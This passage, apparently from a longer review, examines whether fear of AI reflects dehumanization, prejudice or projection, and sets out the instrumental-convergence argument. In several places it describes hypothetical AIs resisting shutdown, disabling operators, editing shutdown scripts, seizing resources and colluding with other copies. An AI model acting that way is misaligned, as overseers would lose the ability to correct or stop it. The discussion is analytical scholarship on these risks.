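*Dehumanization* (Haslam, 2006) argues that people have two ideas of what makes someone human. Some traits, including self-control, refinement, moral sense and rational thought, seem to set humans apart from other animals. Others, including emotion, warmth, curiosity and a will of one's own, seem central to human nature even if animals share them. When Haslam and his collaborators asked people to rate personality traits in both ways, the traits rated most uniquely human were generally not those rated most central to human nature.

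People who deny others uniquely human traits see them as coarse, childish or driven by appetite. Haslam calls this animalistic dehumanization, and it is common in ethnic conflicts, where people compare their enemies to rats or apes. In mechanistic dehumanization, people see others as cold, rigid and unfeeling, like machines. Critics of modern medicine, for example, complain that it treats patients as passive objects and ignores what they feel.

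Animalistic dehumanization goes with disgust and contempt, but Haslam thinks the mechanistic kind goes with indifference, because people who seem like machines appear to lack the independent will that provokes strong emotion. If the public thought of AI as a machine without independent will, they should feel little about it and have no reason to suspect it of plotting.

The stereotype of businesspeople comes closer to the AI that people fear. In tests of how readily people associate ideas, Loughnan and Haslam found that people linked artists more with animals and businesspeople more with automata. People also linked businesspeople with uniquely human traits, which fits the stereotype of someone rational and self-controlled but hardhearted. Such a person can plan very well. The chairman in Knobe's story fits the stereotype, but he is indifferent to the environment rather than out to damage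 it.

### Competent but cold

According to the stereotype content model, groups that seem competent but cold attract envy and wariness. *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002) argues that people see high-status groups as competent and groups they compete with as cold.

This suggests how fear of losing a job to AI could turn into suspicion of its motives, a step that integrated threat theory does not explain. An illustrator who sees image generators as competitors may come to feel that they are against her. She would be making a mistake, because competition is poor evidence of ill will. Two people who apply for the same job usually don't want to hurt each other.

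AI fits the model only loosely. *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (2023) cites earlier research in which people rated the AI they interacted with as more competent than warm, but adds that this may depend on the system. This finding also doesn't show that people saw AI as cold, since they could rate it as fairly warm and extremely competent.

People respond strongly to warmth in machines. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites evidence that warmth affects trust in AI more than competence does. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, describes studies in which people preferred robots that seemed warm, such as ones that offered encouragement during a card game, even if the robots made mistakes. Brief encouragement would probably not win over people convinced that machines meant them harm.

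### Do people think their enemies are mindless?

The psychologist Harriet Over suggests a solution to the puzzle in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*. She doubts that people often see hated groups as less than human. She points to a Nazi text from 1944 that called Jews parasites and an infection, but also slanderers who wanted to dominate the world, even though a parasite cannot slander anyone. On her view, the propagandists compared their victims to parasites to make them seem disgusting and threatening, while still thinking of them as people.

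Over argues that persecutors often attack a group *because* they think it has human vices such as cunning and spite. She also doubts that seeming less than human puts anyone in danger. People look after babies and pets devotedly, even though they think both lack many human abilities.

If Over is right, the scheming AI described in the hostile-motive claim is much like a hated human outgroup, and it isn't odd that people credit it with a mind. But Over also says that it would be extremely unusual to call a machine spiteful. Expecting AI to turn on humanity out of hatred is very similar, so people who expect this can't be thinking of AI as a machine in the ordinary sense.

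Over suspects that Haslam's list of human traits is too flattering because he asked people how humans differ from other species. If he had asked how humans differ from angels, people might have mentioned greed, jealousy and spite. So a study that finds people see an outgroup as lacking human traits may show only that they think less well of the outgroup.

In *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) reply that Over attacks a straw man. They treat dehumanization as a matter of degree, so a group can seem less human than others and still have many human traits. They also regard words like "spiteful" mainly as ways of condemning people, and want to measure dehumanization separately from dislike. In *Commentary on Over (2020)*, Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021) found her objections exaggerated but her suggestions for research useful.

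One of those suggestions could settle part of the dispute. In *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis*, Over proposes asking people how far both positive and negative human traits apply to each group. People who see an outgroup as less human should think it has less spite and jealousy as well as less warmth and depth, whereas people who merely dislike it should think it has less warmth but more spite. *Dehumanization after all* reports that Enock and colleagues (2021) found no significant dehumanization of outgroups in any of their studies, but it disputes their method and says that most earlier research had already accounted for whether traits were positive or negative.

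Researchers could easily run Over's test on AI. People who picture AI as a cold machine should rate it low on warmth, spite and jealousy, while people who picture it as a hostile outgroup should rate it low on warmth but high on spite. A survey that measures only warmth cannot distinguish the two groups.

People may also deny a group one kind of mental capacity while crediting it with another. Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, counted words for two kinds of mental state, experience and agency, in 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda published between 1927 and 1945. In the years before the Holocaust, propagandists increasingly denied that Jews had basic human experiences. After the mass killings began in 1941, they credited Jews with more agency. Landry and colleagues suggest the propagandists were now demonizing Jews by portraying them as highly capable of planning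 but morally subhuman.

The evidence is thin, because only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse, and more of the missing months came before the killings began. But the demonized enemy resembles the AI villain of films, which plans brilliantly and has no conscience. The Nazis' accusations were lies about innocent people. They show that people can invent such an enemy without evidence, but they don't show whether any real AI will be like one.

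### When machines make people seem less human

Ideas about machines also affect how people see one another. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that people who saw signs of feeling in a machine then saw other people as less human. They call this assimilation-induced dehumanization. When two things seem alike, people tend to judge them more similarly. Most people think a robot has less of a mind than a person, so seeing the two as alike tends to make them credit the robot with more of a mind and the person with less.

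In one experiment, 280 people read an article about AI. One version said AI could understand emotions and respond with empathy, and the other said it could not really do so. Participants then placed AI and an average person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully developed human). Those who read about empathetic AI put AI at 41 and the average person at 78. The others put AI at 27 and the average person at 83.

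After reading about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses, the participants also chose between an Amazon gift card and a Costco one, to be awarded by lottery. Of those who had read about empathetic AI, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others. Kim and McGill take this as a sign that the first group was less bothered by how Amazon treated its workers.

Intelligence alone did not have this effect. In another experiment, 651 people read about an AI therapist that responded to subtle emotions, an AI that made sophisticated medical diagnoses, or a simple program that summarised survey answers. They then rated people in general on a seven-point dehumanization scale, which included items such as "mechanical and cold, like a robot". Scores averaged 3.12 after the therapist, significantly higher than the 2.92 after the diagnostic program and the 2.86 after the survey program, which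 did not differ significantly from each other. The therapist mainly increased mechanistic dehumanization.

The effect reversed when the robot had superhuman abilities. Kim and McGill showed 451 people a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing or doing parkour. Dancing made it seem to have more of a mind.

| What participants read about Atlas | Dehumanization after dancing | Dehumanization after parkour |
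|---|---|---|
| It can sense its surroundings and make its own decisions | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| It can also see in infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray | 2.83 | 3.16 |

Kim and McGill think that X-ray vision made Atlas so unlike a human that people contrasted the two, which made humans seem more human. If people had been belittling humanity because a superior machine made them feel inadequate, the superhuman robot should have made them do it more. The results also stayed much the same after Kim and McGill adjusted for how threatened people felt by the robot. The effects were small, but they suggest that a machine can change how people see each other without seeming like a rival.

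*Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects* reports a similar link outside the study of robots. In its four studies, people who tended to see human traits in objects also tended to dehumanize other people and to support dehumanizing policies. This correlation does not establish that one tendency causes the other.

### When robots bring people together

Other research suggests that robots can improve relations between human groups. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, report six studies with 3,312 people in total. They argue that thinking about robot workers makes differences of race and religion seem less important by reminding people of what all humans have in common. They call this sense of shared identity panhumanism.

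This finding and Kim and McGill's could both be right, though they may look like opposites. A robot that seems to have feelings may make people see less difference between humans and machines, while a robot that takes people's jobs may make them see more. Atlas with X-ray vision fits this explanation, since it too was plainly different from humans.

Automation does not always reduce prejudice. According to a summary by the Institute for the Future of Work, the countries that are automating fastest have high levels of prejudice against outgroups. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to how people experience automation. If a factory gradually stops replacing staff who leave, its workers face more competition for jobs with no obvious cause, and may become hostile to other groups. If a robot visibly takes over a colleague's work, workers are more likely to feel that all humans are in the same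 position.

In a newspaper article, *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced*, the three researchers compare robot workers to the invading aliens in the film *Independence Day*, who lead the people of Earth to put aside their differences. But a robot on an assembly line can make its human colleagues feel united without anyone thinking that it wants to destroy humanity, as the aliens do.

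### Moral concern and expected attacks

Dehumanization researchers mostly study how people treat others, including whether they will help a stranger, tolerate bad working conditions or support violence against an enemy. If their findings apply to AI at all, they should help explain why someone might delete a chatbot without misgivings, or care less about a warehouse worker after watching a robot dance. The findings are much less useful for explaining why anyone would expect the chatbot to attack them.

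The two questions can even have opposite answers. Someone who sees AI as an unfeeling object has little reason to care about its welfare or to suspect it of hatred. In the first Corion experiment, moral concern and expected harm rose together. Over's account of human enemies is more relevant to the fear of hostile AI, because it concerns groups that people consider malicious. But it describes attitudes to humans, and researchers would still have to find out whether people see the same malice in machines.

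### Is AI cold and competent?

Whether "cold and competent" is unfair to AI depends on what "cold" means. It could mean that AI has no feelings, seems unfriendly, or doesn't care what happens to people. Researchers often combine several such meanings. *From tools to thieves* (2025), which studies the metaphors people use for AI, describes warmth as being seen as friendly, trustworthy, kind and caring. A con artist can be friendly without caring what happens to people, so a single warmth score may hide the part that matters most for safety.

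If AI systems feel nothing, calling them cold is accurate in one sense, but their coldness is not evidence of malice. If hatred is a feeling, these systems are also incapable of it.

"Cold" is often the wrong word for an AI's manner. *Personalized to Persuade* points out that a chatbot can be instructed to be warm or neutral. A person's friendly manner is some evidence of good intentions, because it can be hard to fake for long, but a chatbot's may show only that it was instructed to be friendly. A developer could give that instruction to a dangerous system as easily as to a safe one. If people trust a chatbot more because of its tone, their judgment is distorted towards trust.

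Under the danger-without-hostility claim, some future AI would be close to "cold" in the sense of not caring. The builders in Torres's example are cold in this sense, and competent. Someone who calls AI cold and competent may therefore be repeating a stereotype about machines, or may have understood the main technical reason for worrying about them.

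## Whether AI risk arguments rest on prejudice or projection

Most experiments so far have studied the general public, and people who argue professionally that AI is dangerous might have better reasons. Robin Hanson doubts that they do, and thinks they treat AI as a foreign tribe. Steven Pinker, Yann LeCun and the science fiction writer Ted Chiang also trace the worry to psychology, but they think the mistake is to imagine that AI will be like us. These accusations are hard to combine, because imagining AI as too human should make it seem less alien.

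### Hanson's argument

In 2023 Hanson recorded conversations about AI risk with more than a dozen people, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the investor Jaan Tallinn. He did so because of a persistent disagreement between AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. In a study by Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock, the median AI expert gave a 3.9% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Hanson had heard a rumour that the study covered four dangers, and that AI was the only one where long discussion failed to close the gap.

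He summed up the conversations in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, and his argument runs roughly like this:

1. People disagree about AI risk mainly because some are more partial than others to humans over AIs.
2. More partial people see AIs as more selfish, more deceptive, more alike, and more inclined and able to join in a violent revolution.
3. Even without AI, our human descendants would come to differ greatly from us. They would displace us, and might use deceit and violence to do it.
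4. AIs are no more likely than those descendants to do terrible things or to have worthless values.
5. So the extra fear of AI is group bias.

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the argument that fear of AIs is prejudice and spells out its premise that AIs are no worse than human descendants. He points out that the whole argument depends on this premise. If AIs really are more likely to kill people than human descendants are, it is sensible to fear them more.

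Hanson has two main reasons for doubting that AIs will turn on humans. Companies will build AIs to fill roles that humans fill now, so he expects AIs to share many of our values and habits. He also thinks that law and competition keep the peace among humans much more than goodwill does. In his Quillette article, he notes that working adults could band together, kill all the retirees and take their property. He thinks they hold back because they fear punishment, and because the next coalition might come for them, and that the same fears should restrain AIs.

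The example of the retirees is less reassuring than it seems. Most workers have retired parents or friends and expect to retire themselves, which gives them reasons to leave retirees alone that an AI would not have.

### What the correlations can show

Hanson's evidence for bias is that people who hold one of the views on his list tend to hold the others. He writes that these correlations would be "puzzling and hard to explain" if partiality did not drive the views. He gives no measurements, and the people he talked to were not a random sample, but the pattern is believable. In the Clearer Thinking survey, a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in people's worries about AI.

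The correlations are fairly easy to explain, though. Suppose an engineer studies how developers train AI and concludes that they can't control what goals it ends up with. She will then expect AIs to have stranger values than her grandchildren and to be more likely to deceive people, and she will want humans to stay in charge. By Hanson's measure she is highly partial to humans, but her partiality comes from a belief about engineering.

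Hanson concedes that causation can run in both directions, "from seeing differences to othering as well as from othering to seeing differences". This weakens his argument considerably. If people became wary of AIs because they had concluded that AIs were different, their wariness is not a sign of bias unless that conclusion was itself biased. Correlations alone cannot show which came first.

There is some evidence that the partiality exists. In *Substratism*, Ali Ladak and four colleagues use five preregistered studies to investigate a moral bias against AIs for being made of silicon and wires instead of flesh and blood. They note that people grant AIs little moral concern even when the AIs are described as indistinguishable from humans. But people can care little about AIs without expecting them to attack.

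A reader of Hanson's post suggested that the two sides have a more basic disagreement. Hanson assumes that future AIs will have values and beliefs, so preferring our own looks parochial. Many worried people think that AIs may have no values and may be mindless processes that push the world towards some outcome. The reader asked whether anyone would welcome a future in which automated factories kept building self-driving Teslas after the last human had died. People who dread that future don't see the factories as a rival tribe. They may be wrong about what AI will be like, but their mistake would be failing to recognize that it has a mind, which is not how people usually come to believe that AI is hostile.

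Hanson also writes that being on the autistic spectrum plausibly makes him more tolerant of unusual styles of thought, but that this "doesn't obviously make me wrong". That is fair, and the people he disagrees with could say the same about whatever makes them less tolerant.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith accepts that AI risk is about fearing an uncontrolled "other", and asks whether such fear is always a vice. He imagines Bob, who differs from most people in that he likes to murder. It is reasonable to fear what Bob would do with power, and to try to stop him. Carlsmith adds that people have a long history of mistaking harmless differences for dangerous ones like Bob's. The way to avoid this mistake is to find out what the feared person is like.

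Carlsmith also denies that worried people are prejudiced against machines as such. He says that people like Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like current methods, are generally happy to care about the welfare of sentient AIs, whatever their minds are made of. This is his impression rather than a survey finding, and he thinks that writers on AI risk still give too little attention to how humans might mistreat digital minds. But if he is right, some of the people whose fear Hanson most needs to explain are not prejudiced against machines.

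Carlsmith's main complaint is that Hanson assumes, with little argument, that AI values will be similar to ours. Carlsmith doesn't try to prove that they will be alien, but training an AI to do a human job does not guarantee that it has human values. An AI bookkeeper might keep honest accounts because it values honesty, or only because its training rewarded accounts that passed an audit. It is also unclear who would enforce the law against AIs if they came to hold most of the hard power. Legal penalties work on people partly because nobody can defeat the police and the army alone.

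He takes the comparison with human descendants more seriously, but he thinks it may lead to a conclusion Hanson doesn't want. Suppose that human values would drift, even without AI, until our descendants' world seemed worthless to us. We could then treat the two cases alike either by worrying less about AI or by worrying more about our descendants.

Hanson answers that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not force their values on the future. Carlsmith replies that almost any creature is glad of the process that gave it its values. If we accidentally created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they would be grateful that we had not interfered. He thinks it makes more sense to ask whether the Greeks themselves would approve if they understood how things had turned out. Perhaps we could convince Aristotle that slavery is wrong, and he would be glad that later generations abolished it. Hanson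 can't easily use this defence, because he thinks reason played only a modest part in changing people's values. Carlsmith is still somewhat uncomfortable with controlling what future people value, and he thinks anyone trying to control the values of AIs should be too.

The comparison fits the fear of a strange future better than the fear of being killed. Young people have always replaced their elders, usually without killing them, but AI has no track record of replacing humans, good or bad.

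### Would AIs take each other's side?

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought he had overlooked part of Hanson's charge: people worried about AI expect AIs to behave badly, but they also often picture them as a single side. Psychologists call this outgroup homogeneity, the tendency to see "them" as more alike than "us". For example, a football fan may know that her own club's supporters include both decent people and thugs, but still think of the other club's supporters as thugs.

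The commenter compared AIs to smart people, who could perhaps defeat everyone else if they all worked together. They don't try, because they want different things and don't think of themselves as a side. Stories about AI takeover can obscure how hard it would be for AIs to unite. In one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, "Alex" is sometimes one copy of an AI model and sometimes all the copies together. If the copies had to recruit each other, every copy that heard about the plot could expose it. An AI trained to catch other AIs lying would also have no obvious reason to join them just because they were AIs too.

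This is the most useful part of the othering charge because it identifies an assumption that researchers can check. The assumption may sometimes be correct, since copies of a model are alike in a way that smart people are not, and the University of California researchers mentioned earlier saw models protect other models from shutdown. But two copies of a chess program will play to beat each other. A writer may also have given every copy the same name to keep the story simple, without any feeling about outgroups.

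Another commenter replied that a lack of unity among AIs might not help humans much. Two armies fighting each other can still harm the villagers caught between them. Unless many of the AIs are reliably on our side, the outcome for us could be the same as if they were united.

### The drive to dominate

Hanson thinks people see too little of themselves in AI, but Pinker (2015) argues the opposite in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, writing that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans have both intelligence and a taste for power because they are products of natural selection, which is a competition. Pinker finds it telling that many people who predict disaster never consider an AI that develops "along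 female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

In "Don't Fear the Terminator" (*Scientific American*, 2019), Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people mistakenly link intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain status and have offspring. They suggest that a species descended from elephants or orangutans might not make this mistake. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, and female orangutans, who mostly live alone, do not seek dominance. They also argue that AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection.

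This is a strong reply to the hostile-motive claim. If it is right, our ancestry distorts how we imagine AI. But neither article offers evidence that people who fear AI reason this way, and elephants show only that intelligence can exist without a drive for dominance. Language models did not evolve, but they learned from vast amounts of human writing, much of it by or about people who wanted power, so it isn't obviously a mistake to expect some human traits in them.

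LeCun has since said more about the drives engineers should build into AI. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reports his prediction that AI will surpass humans in every domain but remain subservient, like a brilliant member of staff who doesn't want to be the boss. In August 2025, he called for hardwired guardrails such as subservience and empathy, along with simple rules like not running people over (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*). He compared these to animal instincts. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he still expects scientists to direct AI systems that are better at research than they are. But in a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he warned that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous".

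If AI needs hardwired subservience, the fact that it never evolved isn't enough to make it safe. LeCun's later position is a prediction that engineers will get the design right, and people can doubt that prediction without projecting anything onto the machine.

### Control as a means

The usual reply to Pinker and LeCun is that an AI could seek control as a means to something else, without any drive for control itself. LeCun and Zador argued about this on Facebook in 2019 with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who worries about AI risk, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. Russell described a robot with "no hatred, no desire for power", whose only reward is for fetching coffee. If a human might switch it off first, and it has a button that disables the human, its best plan includes pressing the button.

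LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to resist once it had delivered the coffee, that its designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, and that other machines could police it. He added that a car without brakes would also kill people, which is why engineers fit brakes.

These answers may be good, but they don't concern the psychology of people who fear AI. LeCun first attributed the fear to a confusion about intelligence, but ended by arguing that engineers could prevent the danger. Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher, tried to summarise the debate and concluded that the main disagreement was over whether people can handle misaligned goals. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. A later *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* doubted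 that the participants had changed their minds much.

Zador still thought the fear was partly projection. Even if a robot had a reason to protect itself, he said, killing people would be a risky way to do it, and we think of it first because humans tend to do it. He compared it to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not the natural answer. He said a robot powerful enough to kill everyone could instead put a forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. Zador may be right that people are too quick to imagine killing, but his alternative would still leave humans without control of the robot.

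In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker also responds to the idea of an indifferent AI, such as one that floods a town to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls such scenarios self-refuting because they require humans clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and an AI brilliant enough to do almost anything but too stupid to understand what it was supposed to do. He says that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence.

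This fits badly with Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and motivation. If being smart is not the same as wanting something, an AI could understand that the engineers wanted the town to stay dry and still have no desire to keep it dry. His point about testing is stronger, but it assumes that tests reveal how an AI will behave once it has real power, and that there will be time to run them. In 2015 he thought nobody would ever have enough economic motivation to build an AI that matched the whole human mind, but AI companies have since found strong economic reasons to try.

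### Corporations as the model

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) thinks that technologists have modelled their fears of AI on companies. He begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI designed to pick strawberries that destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. Silicon Valley's own companies, he says, pursue their goals just as single-mindedly and ignore the consequences. He thinks that billionaires expect AI to stop at nothing because they behaved that way themselves, and that they have unconsciously created "a devil in their own image".

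The strawberry picker in this story has no interest in status or power, so it does not resemble Pinker's alpha males. Chiang acknowledges that Musk was not necessarily worried about a malicious machine. Chiang is therefore criticizing the claim that AI could be dangerous without being hostile, and he thinks people are projecting the behavior of institutions onto AI.

Russell made the same comparison in the Facebook debate but drew nearly the opposite lesson. He said that nobody designed fossil fuel companies to threaten humanity, but they pursued profit so effectively that they outwitted everyone who tried to stop them. Chiang takes the resemblance between companies and the AI of these stories as a sign that the fear is really about companies, while Russell takes it as evidence that something powerful with the wrong goal can do enormous damage without meaning to.

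The psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, objects to Chiang's method, arguing that anyone can find resemblances like these. He jokes that physicists must have invented black holes by projection, since superstar physicists suck up resources that should go to the arts. He also says that the worry began outside Silicon Valley, with Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago, and that the tech world became interested later. If so, the habits of billionaires cannot explain where the argument came from, although they might explain why some billionaires found it convincing.

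Alexander shows that Chiang's inference is weak, but as commenters on his post noticed, he gives hardly any reason to think that AI is dangerous. Other commenters thought he had misread an essay that was really about capitalism. Chiang's one argument about AI itself is that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that it could equally well describe a benevolent genie or a mathematician absorbed in obscure proofs. That is a reason to doubt confident predictions that AI will be harmless as well as confident predictions of strawberry fields.

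Chiang may explain the public's fears better than he explains researchers' fears. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes his later view that when people fear a technology, they mostly fear what capitalism will do with it. This fits people who worry about losing their jobs, and the many Americans who don't trust the leaders of AI companies. But those people are not projecting, because they know that companies are what they are worried about.

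### Machines that want things

Pinker's and Chiang's ideas both appear in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an April 2026 Quanta Magazine essay. It argues that people fear a machine's desires more than its intelligence, because a machine that knows a lot is not frightening until it wants something. The essay traces several famous stories of scheming chatbots to researchers who had prompted much of the behaviour, and suggests that AI companies spread such stories because they make good advertising.

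Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, tells the magazine that chatbots seem to have a survival instinct because they use language so well. Nobody, she says, worries that the video generator Sora will fight to stay on until it has finished a video. But Sora and chatbots differ in more than language. Developers have connected many chatbots to tools that let them run commands and send messages, so people have more reason to wonder what a chatbot will do. A fairer test would show everyone the same actions by the same agent, but give some people a log in fluent first-person English and others a bare list of commands. If the fluent log made the agent seem more determined to survive, language would be distorting people's judgement.

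Mitchell also rejects the argument that an AI would seek power as a means to its goals. She says humans don't work like that, since a person who goes to get coffee doesn't try to accumulate all the resources in the world. But she is predicting how AI will behave from how humans behave, which is itself a form of projection. People who fetch coffee also want to keep their friends and stay out of prison, and an AI might not have any such reason for restraint.

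The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo thinks that an AI could care about its survival only if it had something like a living body, which falls apart unless it keeps itself going. He expects such a machine to be less obedient than current AI and to put off tasks that might make it overheat. The essay concludes that self-preservation has to be a system's core goal and can't be just a step towards another goal. That may be true of caring in Di Paolo's demanding sense, but an agent that didn't care about its existence in that way could still edit a shutdown script, and the operators would lose control of the server. Mitchell herself warns that if AI systems have access to people's bank accounts, "even if they're just role-playing, it could still have catastrophic effects".

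### Too alien or too human

Hanson and Pinker both think that people worry too much about AI, but their arguments conflict, so someone who finds both fairly convincing should not simply add their reassurances together. Hanson expects AIs to inherit a great deal from us, which may include the ambition that Pinker assumes they will lack. If Pinker is right that AIs will lack the drives that evolution gave us, they may also lack sympathy and the fear of punishment, and Hanson can't count on threats to keep them in line.

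A person can make both mistakes at once if they concern different traits. For example, someone might imagine that AI, like many film villains, has the ambition of a human conqueror but no human pity. Attributing the ambition to AI would be projection, and denying it pity would be othering.

For any single trait, though, prejudice and projection predict opposite patterns. Researchers could ask people how much humans want power over others, and how much an advanced AI would. If people project, those who think humans are hungry for power should expect the same of AI. If people see AIs as an outgroup, those with the highest opinion of humans should have the lowest opinion of AI, which is the pattern Hanson says he sees. The survey would also need questions about harmless traits, such as curiosity, because people who give high ratings to everything would look as though they were projecting.

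Existing experiments provide only weak evidence. People were more alarmed by capable androids than by capable robots that were plainly machines. This fits projection better than a simple fear of whatever is different, though worry about jobs could also explain it.

### Which mistake fits which fear

Projection best fits the fear of a machine that rebels. Eileen Yam, who studies public opinion at the Pew Research Center, said in an interview with Wiblin that a notable share of people's open-ended answers about AI mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In the first film, a defence computer starts a nuclear war, and in the second, a spaceship's computer turns on the crew to save itself. The people who named these films may be repeating the screenwriters' projection rather than projecting anything themselves, or they may just be using the titles as shorthand for the idea that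 AI could get out of control.

The charge of othering best fits the fear of being replaced by AIs. Suppose AIs gradually and legally earned most of the world's money and came to run its institutions. Someone who finds this horrifying, but would not mind if equally strange great-grandchildren did the same, seems to be showing the partiality that Hanson describes. They may still have a good reason for it, because if AIs feel nothing, a world that belonged to them might have nobody to enjoy it. Hanson treats this worry as typical of people with this partiality, and it may be, but whether AIs could have experiences is also an open question.

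Neither diagnosis deals as easily with the fear of an AI that treats humans the way builders treat ants. Pinker's point about alpha males doesn't apply here, because builders have no wish to dominate ants. Hanson could say that people exaggerate how far an AI's goals would differ from ours, and Chiang could say that they exaggerate how ruthlessly it would pursue its goals. Either might be right. But we can't know whether people are exaggerating unless we know what goals AI systems are likely to have and how they would pursue them, and we can't learn that by studying frightened people.

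## How danger could arise without hostility

The best-known argument that AI could be dangerous without being hostile starts from the fact that some things, such as staying switched on, are useful for almost any purpose. If the argument is right, an AI could resist its operators without disliking them, and people who fear this need not be picturing an enemy. But the argument also makes assumptions about how an AI chooses what to do, and outgroup suspicion could make those assumptions seem more obvious than they are.

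### A robot that only wants to play chess

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro described to a workshop of AI researchers a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is turned off, so it has a reason to stop anyone who tries to turn it off. More computing power would improve its game, so it also has a reason to break into other machines. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot would resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. The argument is simple enough that Omohundro's nine-year-old nephew explains it to his friends, according to *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016).

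In the talk, Omohundro said that the robot would act "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Listeners could easily remember the word "sociopath" and forget that the robot's goal is to play chess. The robot has no cruelty or resentment, and harms people only because it gives their interests no weight.

*Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) uses the word "drives" for tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge that the AI feels and struggles to control. Most people file a tax return because not filing would get in the way of other things they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to file one.

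### Five means to unrelated ends

Bostrom lists five means that should help agents with many different goals. The table applies them to two imaginary AIs, one that calculates the digits of pi and one that looks for a malaria vaccine. For each means, the last column gives a case where it would not help or would not be worth pursuing.

| Means | Calculating pi | Finding a vaccine | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
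| Staying in operation | It finds no more digits once it is off | It can't run the next trial once it is off | A copy with the same goal can carry on |
| Keeping its goals | With a new goal, it might stop calculating | With a new goal, it might abandon malaria | Others will only make a deal with it if it changes its goals |
| Thinking better | It finds a faster method | It notices patterns in the trial data | It can get reliable advice from an expert |
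| Better technology | Faster chips | Better laboratory equipment | The new equipment costs more than it saves |
| More resources | More computers | More laboratories | Rivals have already taken what is available |

Not every agent has a reason to seek more intelligence or to preserve itself. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain. Intelligence takes energy to maintain, and the animal no longer needs so much of it. The argument that an AI would try to survive also assumes that its goal extends into the future, so an AI that only has to finish a report by noon has no reason of this kind to keep running after noon.

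Modest goals are not automatically safe. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to keep checking the count, becoming slightly more certain each time. It would continue as long as its goals gave it no reason to use those resources differently or leave them alone. Almost any reason to stop would solve this problem, but only if someone thought to give the AI one.

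### From useful means to harm

An AI can try to keep running without hurting anyone. The argument that such instrumental goals lead to serious harm needs three more premises: the AI's goals conflict with what people want or need, it is capable enough to get its way, and little restrains it. All three hold in Torres's example of the builders and the ants. The builders want the same land as the ants, they have bulldozers, and neither law nor sympathy stops them. The ants would survive if the builders preferred another site, lacked the tools to clear this one, or faced prison for disturbing a nest.

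An AI's goals can conflict with people's because its developers asked for the wrong thing. Thorstad (2026) quotes an example from Stuart Russell in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, in which people ask a superintelligent AI to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given everyone on Earth tumours, because this is the fastest way to test treatments. The AI is pursuing a goal that most people share, but the request left out nearly everything else they care about.

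A conflict between an AI and people becomes dangerous when the AI is capable enough to win it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual story, in which an AI improves its own intelligence, gets better at improving it, and soon far exceeds humans. When people notice that its goals are wrong and try to correct them, the AI resists and outwits them. A less extreme version would need only an AI that is better than its operators at the skill that decides the conflict, such as computer security.

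Restraints can be external, such as laws and monitoring, or internal, such as caring about people. Bostrom points out that an AI whose only goal is to calculate pi might cooperate with humans as long as cooperation produced the most digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, it would do that instead, with no change in its goals. An AI's good behaviour under strong external restraints is therefore weak evidence that it has internal ones.

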